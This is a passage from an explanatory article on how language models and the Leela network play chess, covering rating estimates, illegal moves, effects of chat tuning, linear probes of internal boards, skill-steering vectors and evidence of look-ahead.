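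Acher also varied the temperature, which controls how often the program picks something other than the most probable token. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 cut the estimated rating from 1742 to 1519. His figures suggest that it also led to more illegal answers, although he saw no significant effect on legality. At the higher temperature, 29 of about 101 games (29%) contained an illegal answer, compared with 41 of about 338 (12%) at temperature 0.

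Acher also replaced the PGN headers of a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi with those of an invented tournament game, and the model's rating hardly changed (1752 against 1742). So Carlsen's name had no special effect, though some people had supposed it did. Both sets of headers listed player ratings above 2600, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would play worse with low ratings in the header.

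Nearly all of GPT-4's 30 illegal answers, unlike gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's, were real chess moves, so GPT-4 broke the rules more than 20 times as often per move. The comparison slightly favoured GPT-4, because Acher's program repaired GPT-4's incomplete promotions but not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's. Twelve of the 30 illegal answers were king moves, as in the game that broke down at move 31.

### Odd moves and implausible histories

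Carlini pointed out that the model's task is to continue the text, which usually, but not always, means playing well. His example was the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2). Black's best answer is to develop pieces normally. The model replied 2...Ke7, which is about as bad as White's move but is what people tend to play in such games because neither side is serious.

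Carlini then tested the model on tactical puzzles from Lichess. The puzzle files give only a position, as a FEN line, but the model needed a game record, so he matched several thousand puzzles to the games they came from. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. In a puzzle rated 2600, the model found a capture on e5 that seemed to lose its queen but won, because the pawn guarding the square could not recapture without allowing mate. But elsewhere it missed an obvious pawn push.

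The same position can arise through many sequences of moves. Carlini used a program called proofgame to construct a second, legal but absurd history for the puzzle positions. In his example, a player gives away the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight. With these histories, the model solved about half as many puzzles. An engine given only the position would have played the same way in both cases.

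Carlini offered two explanations. The strange moves may have made the record look like a game between weak players, so that weak moves became the more probable continuation, or they may have disrupted the model's internal board. Only the second explanation implies more illegal moves, but his results don't distinguish the two because illegal moves and poor moves both counted as failing the puzzle. A third possibility is that the invented histories made it harder for the model to recall games from its training data, which may have included some of the public Lichess games that supplied the real histories.

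Other tests suggest that the model still followed the rules fairly well in unusual games. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves before the model and Stockfish took over, and only two contained an illegal move. Stöckl's GPT-2 models had managed just a few legal moves from such positions. Acher's result also counters a widely shared claim that random openings made GPT models fail, which he says nobody could reproduce. In another 61 games, the model's opponent played only random moves. Sixteen of these games ended in an illegal answer, always an incomplete promotion or a stray comment. The model won 44 of the other 45 and drew one.

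A player quoted in Slatton's thread deliberately made awkward moves and gave away pieces to create chaos, and the model still made only legal moves. It had made an illegal move late in the middlegame of the player's previous, normal game.

If odd moves lower the quality of the model's play much more than they lower the legality of its moves, Carlini's first explanation looks better than his second. The evidence is indirect, because nobody measured quality and legality on the same positions. Acher did not estimate a rating after random openings because they quickly gave one side a clear advantage. Ten random moves may also disturb the model less than an entire implausible game.

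### Why the chat models did worse

GPT-4 played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was surprising because GPT-4 was OpenAI's newer and generally more capable model. Acher called his results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT models worse at a well-defined problem. Slatton had reached a similar conclusion and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.

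Completion and chat models differ in their input format as well as their tuning. A completion model receives exactly the text that the user writes, so a PGN record in the prompt resembles the PGN records in its training data. A chat model receives the same text wrapped in markers that separate the turns of the conversation. In a Hacker News discussion posted by gregorymichael as *Something weird is happening with LLMs and Chess*, a commenter complained that this makes it impossible to give the model just the text one wants it to continue.

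When Acher sent PGN headers to the chat models, they tended to produce explanations instead of moves. He got better results by telling the model to play the role of a grandmaster and sending each move as a separate message. In his example, the moves of both sides appear as user messages, a format that hardly any game in the training data can have had. GPT-4 sometimes answered with only a move number, and sometimes with a series of moves.

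So the chat models may have lost some of their chess ability in tuning, or they may have kept it and been unable to use it in this format. Tuning can't always cause such a loss, since OpenAI had also tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A clean test would compare one model before and after chat training, with the same prompt, but outsiders had no access to an untuned GPT-4. Acher also didn't know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the two may have been trained on different amounts of chess.

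### Dynomight's comparison

In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight extended the comparison to 13 models, including several from other companies, and played them against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that a model had up to ten attempts to produce a legal move. If all ten failed, the program played a random legal move for it.

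Some Hackaday readers objected to this rule, and allowing so many retries does make the experiment useless for measuring how often the models choose legal moves. But the rule can't explain why most models lost, since it could only help them.

All the models tested lost heavily except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was by then more than a year old. According to Dataconomy (2024), Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, with 3 billion parameters, lost all 50 of its games and failed to protect its pieces. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did only slightly better, with or without instruction tuning, and Qwen 2.5 and Command R also played badly. The test cannot reliably rank the losing models, because losing all 50 games suggests a true score below about 6%, and therefore a rating at least 480 points below the opponent's, but does not show how much lower the rating is.

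Dynomight proposed four explanations, which the forum page *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists:

1. Large enough base models (models before any tuning for instructions or chat) can play chess, and instruction tuning destroys the ability.
2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
3. Some transformer architectures, the designs of network on which these models rest, are better suited to chess than others.
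4. Different types of training data compete, so a model learns chess well only if chess makes up a large enough share of its data.

The Llama results suggest that the first explanation is incomplete. The 70-billion-parameter base model had not been instruction-tuned, yet it still lost to the weakest Stockfish. According to the forum page, the gap between base and chat versions was also much smaller in other companies' models than in OpenAI's. If tuning were the only obstacle, the other companies' large base models should have played well too.

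Dynomight then tried to improve the chat models' play by changing only the prompt. Willison (2024), a software developer who summarised this second post on his blog, highlights two changes that worked. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, each with a list of moves and the move that should follow, improved play a great deal. The second change, which Dynomight called regurgitation, required the model to write out all the previous moves before adding its own, and it improved the play of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time.

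Three examples cannot teach a model chess, and repeating moves already in the prompt adds no information, so GPT-4o must have had some ability that the ordinary prompt did not bring out. Willison describes the repetition as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the board. It may also work simply because, once it has copied out the game, the model is continuing an unbroken game record, as a completion model would. Either effect would improve play, so telling them apart would take further tests, such as having the model write out the position instead of the moves.

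In either case, Dynomight's first explanation is too strong. For OpenAI's models, chat tuning seems to have hidden chess ability at least as much as it destroyed it.

### What OpenAI trained on

The most useful evidence on the difference between OpenAI and other companies comes from an appendix to an OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's answers, with chess puzzles as one of the tasks. According to the appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all from players rated 1800 or higher.

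Text collected indiscriminately from the web has no such cut-off, so somebody at OpenAI must have selected the games. Willison thought this explained why no other company's model had shown any skill at chess as of November 2024.

The statement concerns GPT-4, so applying it to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference, though a reasonable one. It does not give the number of games or their share of the data. It also can't explain why the chat version of GPT-4 played so much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because GPT-4 is the one model known to have been trained on these games. Explaining that difference still requires some effect of chat tuning or the chat format.

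Other research makes it plausible that data matters more than size or design. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained the second-smallest GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, on 91 million Lichess games to produce a model called Allie. They gave it no list of legal moves, but in positions from human games its first choice was legal practically every time. In games of random moves, it was legal 99.9% of the time, or 96.6% when the king was in check. They found that doubling the network's size had little effect on how well it predicted human moves, and that the number of available games was the main limit.

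Llama 3.1 has about 200 times as many parameters as Allie and could not beat Stockfish at its weakest setting. This makes Dynomight's third explanation unlikely, since a standard 2019 design can play well when trained on enough games. The fourth is harder to assess because Allie trained only on chess after its original GPT-2 training, so it had both more chess data and no competing data during that stage. Separating these effects would require training several models on the same number of games mixed with different amounts of other text.

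The match between the cut-off of 1800 and the model's estimated rating of about 1800 is probably a coincidence. The cut-off is a minimum, so the average player in the data was stronger. The two numbers are also on different scales, since the cut-off comes from human games and the model's rating comes from games against weakened engines.

A model can also play above the average level of its examples. Different players make different mistakes, so the most probable move is often better than a typical player's move. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on human games played better than the players in those games when it mostly chose its most probable moves. Acher's temperature experiment is consistent with this, since allowing less probable moves lowered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating by more than 200 points.

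### The suspicion of a hidden engine

Because one model stood out so clearly, some people suspected a trick. In another Hacker News discussion, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, posted by crescit_eundo, one commenter suggested that OpenAI had made a special case for chess to win at a benchmark, and had not bothered to repeat this for later models. Another thought the model recognised a chess game and passed it to a chess engine. Others pointed out that somebody had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations about six months before the model came out.

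The test suggests that someone was interested in measuring chess ability, which could have led OpenAI to add more chess data. The filter that Burns and colleagues describe shows that OpenAI did select chess games for GPT-4. Adding chess data would be a kind of special treatment, but it is different from calling a chess engine.

The model's behaviour is very hard to explain if it was using a chess engine. An engine would not move a pinned piece, begin a PGN comment in the middle of a game, turn its opponent's O-O into O-O-O, or answer the Bongcloud with another Bongcloud. The strongest evidence is that the model's puzzle results halved when Carlini changed only the moves leading up to the position, whereas an engine chooses its move based on the position itself. OpenAI could in principle have built a system that occasionally called a weak engine and otherwise relied on the model, but no such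 system is needed to explain the results.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the model's moves came from a chess engine. They measured how often programs predicted human players' moves in Lichess games, from beginner to expert level, leaving out the first five moves. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia, a family of networks designed to imitate human players at particular rating levels, and 55.7% for Allie. We would expect this result from a model that has learned to continue human games, while someone passing off an engine's moves as the model's own would have had little reason to make them this human.

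### What a rating of 1800 shows

The estimates agree fairly well. Slatton's estimate and the one from the 150-game test were both about 1800, and Acher settled on 1750, plus or minus 50. But all of them were based on games against weakened versions of Stockfish, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the model would do against people. Acher first equated 1750 with the top 30% of Lichess blitz players. After a reader reminded him that Lichess and FIDE ratings differ, he kept the 1750 estimate but converted it between the two scales, which put the model in the top 15%.

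His treatment of illegal answers made a smaller difference. The model's rating was 1743 when he excluded the games that contained one and 1696 when he counted them as losses. The gap is small because the model was already losing most of those games. If a model gave illegal answers in the same percentage of games, but from winning positions, counting those games as losses would lower its rating far more.

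The rating shows that a language model could play complete games at roughly the level of a decent club player, which no earlier one had done without special training. It doesn't show how the model chose its moves. Predicting the next word is the model's task, and a network could in principle use look-ahead to do it, though Carlini assumed that this one does not. The model might have solved the puzzle with the queen capture on e5 by calculation, or by recognising a familiar pattern of pins and back-rank mates.

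Some of the model's losses suggest that it often failed to check its opponent's reply. It lost to a colleague of Carlini's after reaching a strong position and then sacrificing a rook on move 21 for an attack that looked dangerous but didn't work. In games it lost to stronger versions of Stockfish, Slatton noticed that after making a bad move, the model could still predict the move with which Stockfish took advantage of it. But the model hadn't used that reply to rule out the bad move, as a player looking even one reply ahead would. Slatton thought that adding a small amount of search would raise the model's rating above 2000.

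This observation covers a few games and doesn't rule out look-ahead in others. A stronger test would need the model's activations, but OpenAI never released the network, so researchers had to train their own to study what happens inside a network that plays chess from PGN. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists planned shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and 23 October 2026 for GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo.

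## A small language model with a readable internal board

The methods for finding a board inside a language model come from work on a simpler game, Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line, so discs change colour in ways that aren't written in the list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a GPT model with 25 million parameters, to continue lists of moves from games that a program had generated by picking legal moves at random. The model was given only the names of squares, not the rules or a board. In a later test, reported in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), its first choice was legal in 99.94% of positions.

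Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes got only 76% to 79% of squares right, while non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, reached up to 98%. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a probe might be computing the board itself instead of finding it in the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by labelling discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes worked too. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, because the same rules apply to whoever is moving.

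Both groups also changed the activations so that the probes read a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on that board. But the methods worked poorly on a second model, trained on 132,921 games between people. Either a network needs random games to learn a usable board, or there were too few human games.

### Chess one character at a time

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many. He trained two GPT models from scratch, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. They read PGN one character at a time, so writing Nf3 takes three predictions. The text contained moves but no headers, so it didn't include player ratings.

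The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, they scored 46% and 64%. Karvonen rates that level at about 1300, so by the formula given earlier the larger model would be rated about 1400.

He also checked whether the model was copying games from its training data. In a random sample of 100 of the model's games, each one differed from every training game by the tenth turn. The model can't have been reciting whole games, although individual positions may still have appeared in the training data, since different games can reach the same position.

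### Reading the board with a linear probe

For each square, Karvonen's probe computes

```
P = softmax(A × W)
```

Here A is the list of 512 activations after a given layer of the model, and W is a 512 × 13 table of weights. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each kind of piece on each side. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training the probe adjusts W but not the language model. Each square has a separate W at each layer. Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's".

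The probe can only multiply and add, which is not enough to work out a chess position from a list of moves. If it correctly identifies the piece on a square, the network must already have done most of that work.

Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the models had seen. The best probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller. He also trained the same probes on networks with random weights, and these scored about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty and some pieces stay on their starting squares for most of the game. A score of 75% means getting about 16 of the 64 squares wrong on each board, compared with about one wrong square every four boards for the larger trained model.

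An average over squares could hide poor results on rare pieces, so Karvonen also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted pieces that are really there with the share of real pieces that the probe finds. These scores were at least 0.98 for every kind of piece in the larger model, compared with about 0.47 to 0.67 in the untrained network.

### Erasing a piece

Karvonen tested whether the model uses its internal board by removing pieces from it. In his example, the model is playing White and is about to play c3, moving the pawn on c2.

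1. He takes the 512 weights that the probe for c2 uses to detect "my pawn". These define a direction, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more confident the probe is that the pawn is there.
2. While the model processes the game, he subtracts a multiple of this vector from its activations: x′ = x − αp, where x is the activations, p the vector and α the strength of the edit. In the larger model, he does this at five of the 16 layers.
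3. He leaves the text unchanged, so the game record still implies a pawn on c2.
4. He takes the pawn off a separate copy of the board, samples five moves from the model at temperature 1, and checks whether they are legal on this altered board.

He repeated this in 5,000 positions, which gives 25,000 moves for each row of the table.

| Model | Activations edited | Legal on altered board | Legal on real board |
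|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | no | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers | yes | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | no | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers | yes | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Without the edit, only about 41% of the moves are legal on the altered board, mostly because the model outputs moves for the piece that was removed. The edit raises this to 92% for the larger model.

If the edit only discouraged the model from writing "c3", its other moves should still be legal on the real board, where the pawn remains. The last column shows that nearly 15% of them are not. One cause Karvonen gives is a piece moving onto the erased piece's square, such as a queen going from d3 to c2. Of the edited model's moves, 92.0% are legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% must be legal only on the altered board. Only 0.1% of the unedited model's moves are illegal.

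So erasing a pawn from the internal board changes where the model moves its other pieces, as the rules require, even though the pawn is still there according to the text. This experiment is much better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model uses the board to choose moves, not just that a reader can recover the board from the activations.

Karvonen erased pieces belonging to the side to move and checked whether the resulting moves were legal, but he did not check whether the model's preferences among legal moves changed sensibly. For example, adding a black knight on c6 in the Légal position makes Nxe5 a blunder, so the model should become less likely to play it.

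### Why the edit sometimes fails

The edited model still makes illegal moves 8% of the time, about 80 times its normal rate, partly because the edit's strength is fixed. When Karvonen searched for the best strength in each position separately, about 98% of the moves were legal. That figure is an upper bound, because the search used the legality of the resulting moves to choose the strength. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports nearly perfect edits of Othello-GPT's board, so the method is not inherently limited to 92% legal moves.

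After Karvonen erased the pawn on c2, the probes still found the other pawns, but less distinctly. Some interference is unavoidable. With 64 squares and 13 possible contents for each, the probes use 832 directions, but a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. Subtracting one direction therefore changes the readings for others, whereas a chess program stores each square separately and can clear one without affecting the rest.

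The board is also spread across several layers. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller model, the best result was 85.5% legal moves, from a layer in the middle of the network. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit, presumably because the move was nearly determined by then. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly describes Othello-GPT's board as something that several layers build up and use at the same time.

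This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Karvonen's. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models the size of the smallest GPT-2, some of them on Karvonen's Lichess games. They concluded that in most of the models, the board found by a probe had no causal role in predicting the next token. In one test, an opponent chose whichever legal moves made the probe's reading least accurate. The ordinary Lichess-trained model rarely replied with an illegal move, and in 81% of the cases where it did, the probe's board was still accurate enough to rule that move out.

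But their probes read the last layer, where Karvonen's edits had also stopped working. The model could be using a board in its middle layers and carrying an unused copy to the last layer. Still, their finding shows that an accurate board somewhere in the network does not guarantee a legal move.

### A model that imitates weak players

Weak and strong players choose different moves, so a model can predict moves better if it estimates the players' skill. Karvonen's models were given only the moves. Between turns 25 and 35, a probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

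To see whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players, and subtracted one average from the other:

```
skill vector = average for strong players − average for weak players
```

He then added a small multiple of this vector to the activations at every character, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0. In half of the experiments, the games began with 20 random moves. The table gives the models' scores.

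| Model and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(The 69.6% is higher than the 64% given earlier because Karvonen limited Stockfish's search differently in these games.)

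Random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that they make the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. Carlini had offered the same explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's failures after absurd game histories, but he couldn't rule out that the histories had disrupted the model's internal board.

Karvonen's results suggest that the model plays worse after random openings because it imitates weak players. His probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. These openings lowered the model's score by 52.9 percentage points, and adding the skill vector restored half of that loss (26.5 points). In normal games, the vector added only 2.7 points. If the random moves had only made the model lose track of the pieces, steering it towards the style of strong players should have helped much less.

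Another possibility is that random moves produce lopsided positions in which the better player often loses. Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, checked this in a forum discussion. Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 from the normal start, the same after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. In a match between levels 15 and 9, the stronger side did somewhat better after 20 random moves than without them. The stronger engine always had White, which may have raised its scores, but none of these matches showed a drop close to the one from 70% to 17%.

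Imitation probably accounts for a large part of the drop, but not all of it. Half of the loss remains after adding the skill vector, and errors in tracking an unfamiliar board could explain much of the rest. The evidence for imitation is also uncertain. The skill probe was trained on human games, so it may label anything unlike a strong player's game as weak. The skill vector may also contain other differences between the two sets of games, such as how orderly the positions are.

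If so, a rating partly reflects the level of play the model predicts from the text, and can understate its ability. The choice of training games has a similar effect. According to karvonenadam, a model he trained on Stockfish's games was 100 to 200 points stronger, though he notes that testing it against Stockfish may have helped it.

### Playing better than the training games

Imitating players doesn't limit a model to their level. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games in PGN, also one character at a time. They removed all games with players above a certain rating and named the models after the limit: ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had first rated these levels by having them play bots on Lichess. A model had five attempts to produce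 a legal move and lost if all five failed.

With the temperature close to zero, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above those of any player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, where the model picks moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, they did not surpass those players.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. A model that imitates a group perfectly gives each move the average of the members' probabilities of playing it. If it samples from that average, it gets average results, so it can't beat the best member. Lowering the temperature to τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the right move and the rest split evenly between two blunders. The model's chance of playing the right move is then 40% at temperature 1, 47% at 0.5 and 90%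 at 0.1. The right move gains because it is the most common single choice, even though most players blunder.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. In 100 of ChessFormer 1000's games, lowering the temperature raised its winning chances, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this pattern if players mostly do reasonably well and occasionally make a serious mistake that others would have avoided.

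ChessFormer 1500 did not play better than the players in its training games. The researchers attribute this to less variety in those games, and they did find less disagreement between players in that dataset. They could measure disagreement only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most middlegames. In any case, a majority vote would not remove a mistake that most players make.

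Most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so the model often can't just follow the move most players chose. It has to estimate what many players would do in a position that none of them faced, which takes some generalisation from similar positions. This doesn't require calculation, and the researchers deny that their results are evidence of novel abstract reasoning. A model that plays better than everyone in its training data may just be making fewer careless mistakes.

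### Are these boards coherent?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests (legal-move rates and probes) make internal models of the world look better than they are. Its example is a simple game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Because a column is almost never full, a program that picks one at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

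They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different positions, the model should recognise continuations that are legal in one but not in the other (distinction). A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

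Models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan predicted valid turns nearly 100% of the time, and probes could read the taxi's location more than 90% of the time. But the model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for compression. Replacing 1% of its turns with random valid ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A map reconstructed from the routes of another model, trained on random walks, contained streets that ran in impossible directions.

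The Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, while the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 for compression. When the researchers replaced 10% of the tournament model's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games remained legal, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

This is a concern for Karvonen's result because his models also learned from games between people. Good players avoid bad moves just as consistently as illegal ones, so a model trained only on their games has little evidence of which absent moves are illegal. Karvonen attributed the Othello result to too few human games. He may be right, but more data doesn't always help. A larger taxi model trained on ten times as many near-shortest routes scored only 0.05 for compression.

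The compression test also penalises a model of human play for taking skill into account, which is reasonable. Suppose two move orders reach the same position, one of them full of clumsy moves. A model that estimates skill, as Karvonen's does, should give blunders a higher probability after the clumsy order. If it gives some blunder a 2% chance after that order and 0.5% after the other, it fails the test even if its internal board is identical in both cases. Skill estimation can't explain the illegal moves that the tournament model made after a few unexpected moves.

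Balogh and Jelasity did something similar with chess models, which Vafa and colleagues did not test. Their opponent always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. The ordinary model trained on the Lichess games made legal moves 99.85% of the time in normal play, but this opponent forced an error in nearly 40% of games, and in 86% when the games started with 60 random moves. These errors include wrongly declaring the game over, which is a milder fault than moving a piece illegally. Even so, the model evidently hadn't learned rules that hold in every position.

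Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defended the original claim in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board in similar ways. This makes it unlikely that Othello-GPT was a fluke, but it doesn't address the complaint that a model can represent the board and still handle it badly.

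### A board built from many local rules

A 2024 forum post that Karvonen co-wrote, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, offers a reason for such failures. The team found individual neurons in Othello-GPT that seem to follow narrow rules tied to particular squares. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

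Branwen pointed out about GPT-2 that a network of this type has to rebuild the position for every move. The finished board for one move exists only in the later layers, and the early layers that process the next move can't access it. The network therefore has to rebuild the board in a small number of steps, though it can run many calculations in parallel. A commenter on the post thought that a collection of local rules might be close to the best solution available to such a network. If so, the model's use of such rules doesn't show that it lacks a real board.

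The local rules are also compatible with an internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as a two-step process in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules can carry out both steps, but they may be unreliable, since a rule that fits common arrangements may fail in rare ones. This analysis covers only Othello, but the errors that Balogh and Jelasity provoked in chess are the kind we would expect from such rules.

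Training a network to track the board directly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks of four designs to output the complete position after every move. The largest versions, with about 40 million parameters, got the whole position right at least 99.95% of the time in human games. In random games of the same length, they were right between 96.6% and 99.0% of the time, and in longer random games one of the designs fell to 61%. So the weakness in unfamiliar games doesn't come only from learning to predict moves.

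### An internal board is not yet a plan

Karvonen's edits are good evidence that his models use an internal board, though an imperfect one. They do not show whether the models plan, because he changed the current position and checked move legality in that position. A model that matches patterns and one that calculates could respond to the erased pawn in the same way.

Playing strength doesn't show whether the model calculates either, since a model can play better than the players it learned from just by choosing the move most of them would make. The board is most readable after layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger, which leaves only two and four layers for any calculation that needs the complete board. This is weak evidence against much calculation, because the model may begin evaluating moves before the board is complete. Karvonen guesses that the model works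 out the board and a range of possible next moves while estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers.

That would be a choice among immediate moves. For evidence of look-ahead, researchers have turned to the network inside Leela.

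## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

The network inside Leela Chess Zero receives the complete position instead of a list of moves, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and learns from the results of a search. Although it is not a language model, it is the clearest test of whether a single forward pass can contain look-ahead, because researchers know which later moves to look for and where in the network to look.

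The Leela chess engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines and returns most often to the moves that seem most promising. The experiments described here use only the network, which gives every legal move a probability in one pass through its 15 layers. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Its developers trained it to predict how an earlier Leela, using search, had divided its visits among the possible moves. If the search spent 70 of 100 visits on a knight move, the target for that move was 70%. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting in one pass what a search finds by working through many positions.

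The Leela network also plays well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Lichess bot using a slightly smaller network without search reached ratings above 2600.

Leela avoids two difficulties that arise with language models. It receives the board position as input, so it can't lose track of the pieces while processing a game record. Each square also has its own activations at every layer. The network calculates a move's score from the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also keep information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. The experiments don't test whether Leela follows the rules, because the last step of the calculation removes illegal moves automatically.

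### Puzzles that call for calculation

In the main example puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White checks the king on h8 with Ng6+. Black has to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file, and White mates with Rh4#. In the papers on Leela, each side's move counts separately, so Ng6+ is the first move, hxg6 the second and Rh4# the third.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions are at least three moves long, and kept those that met three conditions:

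1. A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the player's moves a probability of no more than 10%. This removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve.
2. The full network gives each of the player's moves at least 50%. If it had missed the solution, there would be little reason to expect the later moves of that solution inside it.
3. The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, which favours lines where the reply is obvious and there is only one third move to look for.

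About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original collection. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions that Leela solves and don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece.

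### Replacing the activations on one square

The main method is activation patching, which tests whether the network needs the information held in one place. In the example, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of Ng6+.
2. Make a small change to the position that spoils the solution. Here the change is on h6, which has to be empty for the mate to work because the rook attacks the king through it.
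3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original position again, but at one layer replace the activations on one square with the saved ones. Let the rest of the pass continue as usual.
5. Record how far the probability of Ng6+ falls.

The researchers repeated this for each square and layer. A large fall means the replaced activations held information about the original position that the network needed to find the move.

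The change in step 2 must be chosen carefully. An enemy pawn that attacks the square where the knight lands would spoil many sacrifices for an obvious reason, so the experiment would provide no evidence about later moves. A program therefore tried a few hundred small changes to each position, looking for ones that pushed the best move's probability below 10% in the full network but hardly affected the weak one. An obstacle on h6, for example, matters only because of what the rook would do two moves later.

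Jenner and colleagues measure the effect in log odds:

```
log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target square, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

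The two squares left out also have large effects, for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. The changed square (h6) matters most in the early layers because the two positions differ there. The first move's target square (g6) matters most in the late layers because the network calculates the move's score from it. In the layers between, the most important square is often h4, where nothing happens until White's next turn.

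The square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target. The researchers aren't sure why. The reply may usually be too obvious to need much processing, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### From the later move back to the first

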